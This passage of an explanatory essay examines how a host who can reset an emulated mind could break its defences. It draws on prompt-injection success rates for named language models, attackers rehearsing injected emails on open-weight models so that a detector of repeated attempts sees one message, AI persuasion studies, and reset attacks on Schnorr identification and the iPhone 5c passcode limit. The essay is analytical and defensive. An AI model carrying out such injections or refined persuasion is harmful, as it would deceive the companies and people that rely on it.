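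The provider can also add memory to the model itself. This memory would have to cover all users to catch an attacker who opens new accounts, but then one customer's private conversation could affect the model's replies to another. Employers of an emulated accountant would face the same problem if they told each fresh copy what every previous caller had said.

Other safeguards work within a single conversation. In the tests of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's additional safeguards cut the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, so the attacker would still succeed more often than not.

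A provider can even stop the system from responding the same way each time. Willison quotes a June 2026 announcement by Anthropic about requests for help in building competing AI models. Its model Fable 5 would still answer them, but Anthropic would make the help less effective, for instance by modifying the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity, and users would not be able to see this. An attacker learns less from a failed attempt if the provider may have changed something since the previous one.

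Time also helps the provider, which can collect the attacks that worked, train a new model to resist them and withdraw the old one. In the newer injection test, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. An attacker who has spent months learning one version's weaknesses may have to start again with the next.

None of this applies to someone who has the model on his own computer. Several companies release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Someone who does can run the model as often as he can afford, with nobody to log the attempts or close his account. He can reuse the same random numbers to repeat a conversation exactly, read all of the model's written reasoning, and keep the old version for as long as he likes.

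Someone with a stolen emulation would be in much the same position, with a fixed copy, no witnesses and no limit on attempts except the cost of computing. The accountant could change her habits, and her firm could train her to recognise fraud, but the copy would know only what she knew on the day of the theft.

The owner of an open-weight language model may have little reason to persuade it, because he can retrain it instead. Software can calculate how to adjust the model's parameters to make a wanted reply more likely. Nobody knows how to do this for a model of a brain, so a thief with an emulated mind might depend on persuasion for much longer.

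The poor results of open-weight models in safety tests don't measure the holder's advantage, because the attacks in those tests come from outsiders. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, injection attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for another open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The victim of such an attack would be the person who holds the model, perhaps a company that uses it to answer emails. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told reporters that such a company needs to know whether the model behaves reasonably by default, since it won't have the developer's own protections around it.

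Open release also makes it easier to attack a company that uses the model to process email. An attacker can download the same model and test emails on it privately, failing 10,000 times without anybody knowing. When he has an email that works nearly every time, he sends it to the company once. The company's logs then contain a single strange message, so a detector that looks for repeated attempts finds none. If the company changes its instructions to the model or retrains it, an attack that worked on the public version may fail.

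A thief could use a stolen emulation in the same way. He can get some things from the copy alone, such as a password the original accountant hasn't changed. For others, such as approving a transfer on her own phone, he needs the accountant herself, who remembers every call she has ever had. He could rehearse on the copy until one version of his story worked 95 times in 100, and then call her once. Her experiences since the theft would protect her, because he can't rehearse against them. If she has since been to a talk about telephone fraud, or fallen out with the sister he plans to impersonate, the 95% no longer applies to her, and he will find that out only when he calls.

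## Tuning persuasion on other people or on simulated stand-ins

Most of the attacks described so far need a copy of the target that the attacker can restart. One reader of Christiano's post suggested that an attacker might not need one. Anyone who can exchange messages with a digital person could train a model on the exchange, then use it to predict how that person would respond if rewound. The reader expected future AI models to have had extensive practice at imitating people in general, so a surprisingly small sample of one person's messages might be enough. A guarantee that nobody can restore the accountant wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker could rehearse on the imitation instead of a stolen copy.

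The reader could think of only partial remedies. Every reply the accountant sends depends on her state of mind and so reveals something about it. She could pass her messages through a program that rephrases them, or talk only to people she trusts not to keep records, though that would make it hard to form lasting friendships with outsiders.

Researchers can test parts of this idea on living people, whom they can't reset either, but the results apply to emulations only by analogy. The studies below had only what people wrote, said or chose. The host of an unencrypted emulation could also record its brain activity, which the reader thought would make an imitation more accurate.

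### How well a model can imitate one person

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built imitations of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours on their life and opinions. The researchers then gave a language model the whole transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words, and told it to answer as that person would.

The researchers tested the imitations on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes and circumstances. The imitations chose the person's own answer 69% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. When the participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 81% of the time, so the researchers called the imitations 85% as accurate as the people.

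The team has since rerun the study with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Given only a few facts such as age, race and politics, the model chose the person's answer 60.4% of the time. Adding the interview raised that to 69.4%, and adding survey answers as well raised it to 72.8%, compared with 79.5% for the people themselves. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from a few basic facts about a person. A short interview gives most of the benefit of a full one, since accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript. An attacker may need little material, at least to predict opinions.

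Choices about money were harder to predict. Participants also played five economic games for real stakes, including one where a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview-based imitations missed the person's choice by 0.28 on average. Predicting the group average for everyone was equally accurate. A smaller model trained on the participants' own data reduced the error to 0.24, but it did this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. An attacker who wants a signature or a password is asking for a decision with consequences, which is more like these games than like an opinion survey.

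Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used existing "digital twins" of 2,058 people, each a language model given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises the original results for these twins as 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the participants' consistency with themselves. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article.

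The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 would mean that every answer matched. The same language model scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with demographic facts alone, so the 500 answers added almost nothing. Random answers scored 0.629.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether the twins captured differences between people. For each outcome, they correlated the twins' answers with the real answers across all participants. The average correlation was about 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Earlier work had reported much higher correlations, partly because it correlated each person's answers across questions. By that measure, a twin of the accountant does well if it predicts that she prefers $100 to $10 and dislikes parking fines, even though the same predictions would fit almost anyone else.

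*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes twins of crowd workers that answered only when the model was more than 75% confident, about half the time. An attacker would also want to know when an imitation is guessing. The twins' average error was 0.97 on a seven-point scale, which is hard to interpret without a comparison like the one Peng and colleagues made.

### One person in a very long prompt

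Turchin and Sitelew (2024), in *Sideloading*, tried to imitate one person in much more detail. Their method, sideloading, starts with a list of 100 to 500 facts about the person, with those that best predict behaviour first. They add a file of memories and samples of the person's chat messages, and give it all to a language model as one very long prompt. They then revise the prompt using the person's corrections to the result.

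The subject was Turchin himself. After about a month, he and Sitelew estimated that the model got 70% of facts about his life right but captured only 20% of his style and personality, and that its ability to produce original ideas like his was near zero. These are the makers' own estimates for one person, so they are only a rough guide.

Turchin also found that the model worked better when the prompt described an ordinary day, because extreme events produced behaviour that had little to do with his personality. Someone who rehearsed threats on it would probably learn how the language model predicts people in general would react.

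An attacker wouldn't normally have the target's help in correcting the imitation. But Turchin has published his model and the personal data behind it, so anyone can already try as many arguments as they like on an imitation of him.

### What an imperfect stand-in is worth

An attacker with one target needs to know which of many messages would sway her most. Suppose that the messages' strength and the stand-in's ratings both follow bell curves, and that he tests 1,000 messages on the stand-in and picks the one rated highest. On average, its rating will be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Its average real strength for the target, also in standard deviations above the mean, will be 3.24 multiplied by the correlation between the ratings and her true responses.

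With a correlation of 0.2, he gains 0.65 standard deviations. If he could restore her, he would do as well by trying two or three messages on her and keeping the best. With a correlation of 0.5, he would have to try about 12 messages on her to match the stand-in, and with 0.8, about 130.

Nobody has measured this correlation for persuasive messages. The 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found isn't a direct substitute, because they compared many people on one question, while the attacker compares many messages for one person. General knowledge of what persuades people would raise his correlation, but he could use that knowledge without imitating her.

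A stand-in can also be easier or harder to persuade than the people it represents. In *Import AI 422*, Clark describes a Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory study which found that language models playing voters were easier to persuade than human participants. That alone might not hurt the attacker much if the messages ranked in the same order of persuasiveness for the stand-in as for people.

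The rerun by Park and colleagues hints at how this could work for group averages. Their imitations took part in five psychology experiments that the participants had also done. When given interviews and survey answers, the imitations showed effects that were typically about five times too large, but the effect sizes correlated at 0.92 with the real ones. Five experiments are few, and it is easier to choose an approach for the average person than for the accountant. In the wider set of studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answer was about as reliable as the average from ten real people.

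### Learning from thousands of real conversations

An attacker could also learn what persuades people in general instead of studying the individual. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. On average across conditions, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 percentage points relative to people who had no such conversation.

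| Change to the language model | Extra effect, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a trained predictor, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a trained predictor, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Information about the person | 0.43 |

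The predictor is the closest these experiments come to a stand-in for the target. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to estimate how much a person's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the person saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. In a seven-turn conversation, the predictor would score at least 84 replies. This is a little like saving an emulation after every successful step, except that the rejected replies never reach a person and the predictor's scores are based on other people's reactions.

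It raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of the much larger GPT-4o. The gain for commercial models was smaller, possibly because their drafts were too similar to offer much choice.

Information about the person helped least. The language models received the person's starting opinion and their written reasons for it, and in some conditions also facts such as age, education and party. No method gained more than one point from this information. This suggests that a profile of the accountant would add little to a good general approach. But a saved state would let the attacker see how she reacts to each message, which a profile does not.

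### Artificial persuaders against experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people in four experiments, in which 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations. The experts had strong incentives, including a top prize of £1,000, and the debaters among them spent about eight paid hours preparing.

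| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, while 18 professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

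The AI's advantage on opinions seems to come mostly from the amount of information it delivers. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader's claims were false. An emulated accountant might therefore protect herself a little by refusing long, rapid messages from strangers.

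The effects also faded. Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This would matter much less to an attacker who needs a signature today than to a politician who needs votes next year.

### What works on average and what works on her

These experiments show what persuades people on average. We can't tell from them how much more persuasive an attacker could be by restoring the accountant and learning what persuades her in particular.

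Suppose he has 100 arguments, each of which would persuade 5% of people. The same 5% might give in to every argument. The accountant then has a 5% chance of being one of them, and trying all 100 on her is no better than trying one. Or whether one argument works on her might be independent of whether the others do. In that case, if he restores her after every failure, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of the 100 will work.

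An experiment that gives each person one argument at random would show, in both cases, that every argument works on 5% of people. Researchers could try several arguments on each person, but someone who has resisted the first is in a different state when they hear the second. Meincke and colleagues could reset a language model before each attempt, but nobody can do this with a human being, so no experiment has measured how much an attacker gains by searching on one person instead of on many.

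The 2026 experiments give some indirect evidence. The AI was significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders in 45 of the 49 groups examined, which suggests that providing a lot of information works on many kinds of people. If people respond to much the same things, resetting one person to try again adds less to what a persuader can learn from others. But among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI. A different conversation might have persuaded some of the other 52%, or none of them.

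The debaters' coaching let them open an old conversation at any point and read what the AI would have written instead. But they couldn't see how the other person would have replied. A host who can restore a mind could quickly find out by returning it to that point and sending the other message.

Even if something like Christiano's proposed protection stops the attacker from restoring the accountant, the averages help the attacker prepare for his one attempt. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, doesn't release most of the transcripts, partly because transcripts with records of who changed their mind could help someone train a persuasive model. A company that hosted thousands of emulations could collect such records without restoring anyone, through its normal business, from every offer its customers accepted or refused.

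## An identification protocol and a phone that lose their secrets when reset

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker restores the target because an attempt has failed. Restoring can also expose a secret when nothing has gone wrong. The clearest example is a method of proving identity, invented by the cryptographer Claus-Peter Schnorr in the 1980s, that is safe until somebody rewinds it once. The passcode limit on the iPhone 5c failed for a simpler reason. Neither system is much like a mind, so they are evidence about emulations only by analogy, but we can work out what the reset gave the attacker in both.

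### Proving that you know a number

Suppose the accountant wants to prove her identity to her bank. If she sends a password, a dishonest employee could reuse it. In Schnorr's protocol, she proves that she knows a secret number x without sending it.

"25 mod 11" means the remainder when 25 is divided by 11, which is 3. Everyone agrees on a prime number p and a number g whose powers, taken mod p, repeat after q steps. The accountant publishes h = g^x mod p. Calculating h from x is easy, but when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to recover x from h on an ordinary computer.

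A toy version has p = 23, g = 2 and q = 11. If her secret is x = 7, she publishes 2^7 mod 23, which is 13. The protocol then has three steps:

1. **Commitment.** She picks a random number r and sends u = g^r mod p. If r = 4, then u = 16.
2. **Challenge.** The bank sends a random number c, say 3.
3. **Response.** She sends z = r + cx mod q. Here that is 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which leaves 3.

The bank checks that g^z equals u × h^c mod p. Both sides come to 8, so it accepts.

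The random number r hides her secret x. A response of 3 to a challenge of 3 fits every possible x, with a different r for each. For example, it fits x = 7 with r = 4 and x = 1 with r = 0. The bank has also seen u, but when the numbers are large, finding r from u is as hard as finding x from h.

She has to send u before she sees the challenge, because an impostor who knew that the challenge would be 3 could choose a response first, say 9, and work out that u = 12 passes the check. An honest bank, which picks its challenges at random, learns nothing from the conversation, because it could use the same trick to write equally convincing records without her. Cryptographers call this property zero-knowledge.

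### One reset

Suppose an attacker poses as the bank and can restore the program that answers for her. He saves its state just after it has sent u = 16. He sends the challenge 3 and receives the reply 3. Then he restores the program and sends the challenge 5. The program still has r = 4, so it calculates 4 + 5 × 7 = 39 and replies with 6.

Both responses are correct, and neither reveals anything alone. But he now has two equations with the same r:

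z1 = r + c1·x and z2 = r + c2·x (mod q).

Subtracting one from the other removes r, which leaves

x = (z1 − z2)/(c1 − c2) mod q.

With his numbers, that is (3 − 6)/(3 − 5), or 3/2. Dividing 3 by 2 mod 11 means finding the number that gives 3 when doubled. Her secret is therefore 7, because 14 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11.

He needed two runs, and two would still be enough if the numbers were hundreds of digits long. Every run succeeds, unlike most attempts at persuasion, and he finds the secret by comparing the two.

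Instead of saving the program at that exact moment, the attacker could restart it from the beginning, provided that he also restores the random number generator so that the program picks r = 4 again. If it picks a fresh r, the second response doesn't help him. A faulty random number generator can expose the secret in the same way without any reset, as Cryptography Engineering's *Zero Knowledge Proofs* (2017) explains, and similar attacks have worked on real signature systems.

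Resetting breaks every identification protocol that works by proving knowledge of a secret, not just Schnorr's, as Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues (2001) point out in *Identification Protocols Secure Against Reset Attacks*. This is because cryptographers define a program as knowing a secret if some procedure that is allowed to rewind the program could extract the secret from it. That definition lets them prove that an impostor without the secret can't pass. The secret can still stay safe because a real verifier can't rewind the program, as lecture notes from UT Austin explain. An attacker who can rewind it can run the extraction procedure and get the secret.

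Bellare and colleagues were thinking of smartcards. A thief might not be able to read a card's secret contents, but he could reset it to its initial state by disconnecting its battery, then use it again.

### Making the protocol safe to repeat

Canetti, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali introduced resettable zero-knowledge proofs in *Resettable Zero-Knowledge* (2000). *Resettably Secure Computation* (Goyal and Sahai, 2009) describes them as proofs that stay zero-knowledge even if the other side can return the prover to its initial state at any time and force it to reuse its random numbers. An attacker can calculate nothing after any number of resets that he couldn't have calculated without contacting the prover.

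Bellare and colleagues used the same techniques to repair identification protocols like Schnorr's. The bank must first send its challenge in a sealed form that the accountant's program can't read and the bank can't change later. The program then calculates r from the sealed challenge with a secret scrambling function, and sends u as before. Finally, the bank reveals the challenge, and the program responds only if it matches the sealed version.

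If the attacker now restores the program to the moment after it sent u, he can open only the envelope he has already sent, so the challenge and the response are both 3 again. If he goes back to the start and seals a 5 instead, the program calculates a different r, say 9. The response is then 9 + 35 = 44, which is 0 mod 11. His formula gives (3 − 0)/(3 − 5) mod 11 = 4, which is wrong. The two runs used different values of r, so he has two equations with three unknowns.

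The repaired protocol has a slightly weaker guarantee than resettable zero-knowledge. Bellare and colleagues prove that an attacker who can reset the prover does hardly better than one who has only ordinary conversations with it. That is enough to stop impersonation if the original protocol already withstands ordinary conversations. A resettable zero-knowledge proof can't be a proof of knowledge in the usual sense, because the usual definition requires that the secret can be extracted by rewinding the prover, and resettable zero-knowledge prevents this.

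They also describe a simpler method. The bank sends a random message and the accountant's program signs it, using a signature scheme that needs no random numbers or memory. Restoring the program achieves nothing, since it would give the same signature to the same message anyway.

Goyal and Sahai show that for any calculation two parties can make from their private inputs, there is a protocol that stays secure when one party can reset the other. But their definition of security allows the attacker to run the protocol again with a different input. In their example, two millionaires want to find out which of them is richer without revealing anything else. Even a perfect protocol would reveal one answer per run, so a millionaire who can reset the other and claim a different fortune each time can find the other's exact wealth by repeatedly halving the range of possible amounts, just as the buyer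 found the accountant's minimum price.

Goyal and Sahai therefore consider resettable protocols suitable mainly for some kinds of output, especially "cryptographic" ones. For example, a device might sign only documents that meet a certain condition. Someone who resets it 10,000 times can get up to 10,000 signatures, all on documents that meet the condition, but not the signing key.

### The iPhone 5c

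In December 2015, the FBI recovered an iPhone 5c that had belonged to an attacker in San Bernardino, California. The phone's passcode worked only together with a secret key built into its processor, so investigators had to guess the code on the phone itself and couldn't copy the encrypted data to a faster computer and guess there. After five wrong guesses, the phone made the user wait, at first for a few seconds and eventually for an hour. Owners could also set it to erase everything after ten wrong guesses.

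Some experts suggested copying the phone's storage chip before guessing and restoring its contents afterwards. The FBI's director, James Comey, told reporters in March 2016 that this "doesn't work". The government had wanted to force Apple to write software to disable the protections, but it dropped the case that month after getting into the phone another way.

Skorobogatov (2016), in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, then showed that the method did work on a phone of the same model, using parts that cost less than $100. The phone kept its count of failed guesses on the storage chip, so restoring the chip's contents also restored the earlier count. He could make six guesses before the wait reached a minute, then restore the chip and make six more.

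| Passcode | Restoring the original chip | Swapping in copies made beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits | About 40 hours | About 20 hours |
| Six digits | Likely to wear out the chip first | About 3 months |

These are the times for trying every code, so on average an attacker would need about half as long. An attacker limited to ten guesses has a 0.1% chance of finding a random four-digit code. If he can keep restoring, he is certain to find it within two days, provided the hardware survives.

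That condition matters because the chip can take only a few thousand rewrites, and trying every six-digit code would need more than 160,000. Skorobogatov got around this limit by making working copies of the chip. This also halved the time, because he could prepare one copy while using another.

He only had to return one component to an earlier state, because that component held the sole record of the failures. He never copied the processor or the secret key inside it. Someone attacking an emulation might also not need a complete saved state. If the superorganism's guard relied on a written list of yesterday's visitors, an attacker who could restore an earlier version of the list wouldn't have to reset the guard.

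Skorobogatov recommends a code of at least six digits, and preferably eight characters. At his faster rate, trying every combination of eight letters and digits, with capitals counted separately, would take about 50 million years. A long random code is therefore safe even without a limit on guesses. The accountant can't rely on her own judgement in the same way, because she can't know how many arguments an attacker would have to try.

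### Counters that only go up

The general remedy is to keep the count where the attacker can't restore it to an earlier value. Engineers use a monotonic counter, a number stored in protected hardware that can go up but never down.

The same counter can protect a whole saved state. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a program raises the counter each time it saves and stores the new value in the saved state as a version number. If the host restores version 42 after the program has saved version 43, the program detects that its version number is lower than the counter and stops.

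In autumn 2020, Apple added something similar to its chips for passcodes. According to AppleInsider's *Apple quietly upgraded the Secure Enclave for older chips in fall 2020*, "counter lockboxes" hold data for checking the passcode, the number of attempts and the maximum allowed. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes this protected storage as separate from the main storage chip, so restoring that chip's earlier contents no longer resets the count.

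Attackers now target the counters. *Hello Again* (November 2026) describes an attack that defeated counter-based protection on both AMD and Intel computers. The researchers tampered with the communication between the processor and the chip that holds the counter, so that the processor received false values it couldn't tell from real ones. They could then return the protected data to an earlier state and guess the PIN that unlocks Windows. This worked even if the counters themselves could not go down.

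Cloud computing has a problem closer to the emulated accountant's. A confidential virtual machine is a rented computer whose memory the hosting company can't read, much like Christiano's encrypted home. According to *CVM-Store* (2026), these machines have no monotonic counters, so they have to rely on a trusted party elsewhere to keep track of the latest version. Contacting it after every change would be slow, so the paper's system groups changes into batches. The host can still roll the machine back to the last batch the trusted party recorded.

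That gap may be harmless for a database that loses a second of work, but for an emulated mind the harm depends on how much can happen in one batch. If the system recorded the accountant's state once a minute, the host could go back to the start of the current minute and try a different argument.

A counter also doesn't stop copying. If a host starts two copies from the newest saved state, both have the right version number. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 proposals built on SGX, an Intel technology for shielding programs from the computer they run on. About 20% were open to attacks with copies, including some whose counters protected them against old states. An attacker with 1,000 copies of the accountant, all started from her current state, could make 1,000 attempts without rewinding any of them. *On Securing the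 Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) treats old states and copies as separate threats for this reason, and adds a third, reinstalling an old version of the program that has known weaknesses.

Strict protection can also harm the person it protects. If a disk fails and the newest saved state is lost, the accountant will want her host to restore an older one, but the counter would prevent it. Ordinary programs have the same problem, and *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) proposes allowing rollbacks that others can audit. An audit could show that someone had restored the accountant, but she would still have forgotten whatever happened since the backup.

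### Why a personality is harder to repair

Any limit that the accountant keeps in her own head can be reset like the iPhone's count. If she resolves to stop talking to anyone who asks about a client three times, but the host resets her after each question, her count never gets past one. A diary on the same computer doesn't help if the host restores that too.

The phone's designers could move the count to another chip, and cryptographers could redesign the protocol so that repetition was useless. The second approach would be better for her because it needs no protected hardware to count the runs, but it depends on features of the protocol that a mind doesn't have.

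In Schnorr's protocol, the secret affects the response in only one place, where a random number masks it. The accountant's memories and values affect nearly everything she says. Nobody knows how to mask these in her replies, and replies that revealed nothing about her would be useless to her friends as well.

Calculating the random numbers from the input wouldn't protect her either. A host could no longer repeat an argument word for word with different noise, but he could get different noise by adding a comma. A new random number makes the next response useless to an attacker in the repaired protocol, but with a mind it gives the host another chance that she will say yes.

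Sealing the input in advance would work for a written offer but not for a conversation, because people choose what to say next after hearing a reply. Even with a written offer, the host could restore her and seal a different one.

She could still hand over particular tasks to a program that is safe to repeat, such as proving her identity to her bank or holding the key she uses to sign contracts. But if she told it to sign any contract that sells her share in the firm for at least her secret minimum, the buyer could search for that figure as he did before, this time by restoring the program. He would never learn the key, but he would get a validly signed contract at exactly that price. To prevent that, something he couldn't restore would have to limit how many offers he could make.

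## Christiano's proposal for a mind that can be run only once from each state

Most of *Secure homes for digital people* describes a two-part defence, the encrypted home and a guarantee of a single timeline, meaning that nobody can run the person on two different continuations of the same state. In the comments, Christiano called it a fun cryptography problem and possible material for science fiction, not a serious plan. But cryptographers have worked on closely related problems since 2008, and some of their recent results come close to what he wanted.

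### The home

Christiano begins with what he would want if he were a digital person. He would live in a virtual house and control every detail of it. Other people could send him messages, but he would decide whether to hear them and what they looked like. He could visit someone else's virtual world and leave quickly if he disliked it. He could also pause himself for as long as he wanted, or for good.

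A host could override all of this by editing the program, so Christiano would obfuscate it. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can make sense of the code. He has in mind indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody who sees an obfuscated version of one can tell which of the two it came from.

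This works on computations of a fixed length, and a life has no fixed length. Christiano's solution is to obfuscate a small program, the controller, that computes one moment of the person's life at a time. The controller contains a secret key. At each step, the host gives it the person's encrypted state and any incoming message, and the controller does the following:

1. It checks that the state carries a digital signature made with its own key.
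2. It decrypts the state and computes the next moment.
3. It encrypts and signs the new state, and returns it to the host with any reply.

The host stores the encrypted states but can't read them. If he changes a single digit, the signature no longer matches and the controller won't run.

Christiano left the security proof as "an easy exercise for the reader", and joked that such words are especially hazardous in cryptography. A proof is needed because the obfuscation guarantee doesn't directly ensure that a key inside the code stays secret. Shmueli and Zhandry (2025) recount in *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* that cryptographers settled for this guarantee after showing in 2001 that a stronger, more natural one is impossible for programs in general. Other researchers obfuscate open-ended programs directly. Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues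 (2026) do this from weaker assumptions than before in *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, but their guarantee covers only pairs of programs that a particular logical theory can prove equivalent.

The home's software is another weak point. A host could run a black-box search on it, sending trillions of malicious messages to find one that makes it leak the person's code. Christiano thinks this attack would defeat the scheme with today's software engineering unless the home was extremely simple. In the long run, he expects writing a secure home to be easier than making the cryptography fast enough.

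### What it would cost

Christiano estimated that obfuscation would slow the emulation by something like a factor of 10 billion. At that rate, a computer that could otherwise run the emulated accountant at normal speed would need about 19,000 years to compute one minute of her life.

Christiano suggests several ways to avoid most of this slowdown. The host could do the bulk of the work under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the obfuscated controller would only check and decrypt the results. He guesses that this might be 100 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary computing. Or the host could run the brain simulation almost normally and attach a proof that he had done it correctly. Checking the proof would take little computation, but the calculation would also need some disguise to keep the emulated person's thoughts private.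 Christiano would not be surprised if the total slowdown were only a factor of 2, but he also finds 10 or 10,000 plausible. If an hour of ordinary emulation cost $1, an hour in the secure home would then cost between $2 and $10,000. He expects that most digital people will never have this protection, and hopes they will feel secure for other reasons.

Practical obfuscation is still a long way off. In 2020, the year before Christiano's post, Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* reported that simple calculations took several days. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, describe the technique as "far from practical" and replace one of its slowest stages with simpler matrix arithmetic. Their project's 2026 roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, was marked 10% complete. One goal was to demonstrate obfuscation for a program with about 64 bits of input, enough for eight typed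 characters, or at least to estimate the hardware it would need. An ordinary digital signature is hundreds of bits long, so a controller with a 64-bit input couldn't take in the signature it has to check.

It is also unclear which kinds of obfuscation would remain secure against a quantum computer. According to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), all current candidates based on lattices, the usual source of quantum-resistant cryptography, depend on new and non-standard assumptions, many of which are known to be false. This is a difficulty for Christiano's third design, which gives the host a quantum computer.

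### Why old states still run

The controller keeps no memory between steps. Its only record of the past is the encrypted state, and the host can save every state. Suppose the host saved the accountant's state from Monday morning. On Friday he gives it to the controller with a new message. The signature is genuine, so the controller runs her, and she believes it is Monday. Christiano acknowledges that a malicious host can still run several copies of a person, go back to old states, or end the person's life early.

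Software alone can't stop a program from being run again, because the user can always copy it and run the copy. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum point this out in *One-Time Programs* (2008), which studies programs that anyone can run on a single input of their choice and never again. Cryptography Engineering's *One-Time Programs* (2022) gives an example in which Alice emails Bob a document locked with a four-digit PIN. If the program that checks the PIN ran only once, Bob would get one guess, but if it is ordinary software, he can restore his machine after every wrong guess, much as Skorobogatov restored the iPhone's storage chip.

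Something outside the software therefore has to record that a run has happened. One suggestion in the discussion of Christiano's post was to load each person onto a dedicated chip and then blow a fuse, so that nobody could write to the chip's memory again. But anyone who could still read the chip could copy the person and run them on hardware without the fuse.

Goldwasser and colleagues had already argued against protecting an entire processor, because it is complicated and expensive and every calculation it makes may leak information through its power use or timing. They wanted the protected part to be as simple as possible, so that people could examine it thoroughly. Christiano's designs likewise protect only a small device, whose response the controller needs at each step.

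### A device that numbers each input

In the first design, the device holds a secret signing key and a counter. When the host sends it an input, the device signs the input together with the counter's current value, then raises the counter by one. The controller runs the person only if the input carries a valid signature with the right counter value.

Suppose the accountant is at step 5,000 and the buyer offers $524,288 for her share in the firm. The device signs the offer with the number 5,000, and she refuses it. He restores her encrypted state from just before the offer and tries $262,144, but the device now signs with 5,001. The restored state requires 5,000, so the controller rejects the new offer. He can send the old offer again with its old signature, but if her random numbers are part of her saved state, she will refuse exactly as she did before and he will learn nothing.

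The proposal also deals with copies, which an ordinary version counter doesn't. If the buyer starts 1,000 copies from step 5,000, each will accept only the one input that carries that number, so he gets the same refusal from all of them. Tampering with the wiring, which defeated the counters in some computers, shouldn't be enough either, because he would have to forge a signature, and to do that he would have to get the key out of the device.

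Christiano also wants to be able to copy himself on purpose. To do this, a person needs the public key of a second device, ideally signed by the manufacturer to show that the device is genuine. A persuader could exploit this by talking the accountant into authorising 1,000 copies, each tied to its own device, and then making a different request to each. He would first have to persuade someone who remembers him, though, and the copies would know that they are copies.

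A trusted company could do the device's job over the network, but every new input would require a round trip. Christiano adds that someone could live in a home without this protection and install it later. A host who had kept a state from before the installation could still restart the mind from it.

### Devices that release one of two secrets

The second design needs much simpler hardware, essentially the one-time memory of Goldwasser and colleagues, which holds two keys. The user asks for key 0 or key 1, receives it, and can never get the other. A single tamper-proof bit records whether the device has been used. The device never reads the key the user didn't choose, so that key can't leak through the device's power use or timing. Goldwasser and colleagues thought the device could be as cheap and disposable as the radio tags in clothing.

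In Christiano's version, a manufacturer makes many devices, each with a serial number. Each device holds two secrets, which are the manufacturer's signatures on the serial number followed by 0 and on the serial number followed by 1. The accountant's state always contains a list of the 100 devices needed for her next step. To move her forward, the host supplies an input and the serial numbers of 100 new devices for the step after that. The controller puts all of this through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string that looks random, here 100 bits long. Each bit determines which secret the host must take from the corresponding device, and the controller checks all 100 signatures before it runs her.

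Suppose there were only four devices, and the offer of $524,288 gave the string 0110. The host takes secret 0 from the first device, 1 from the second and third, and 0 from the fourth. He then restores her and tries $262,144, which gives 0011. He now needs secret 0 from the second device and secret 1 from the fourth, but both are gone.

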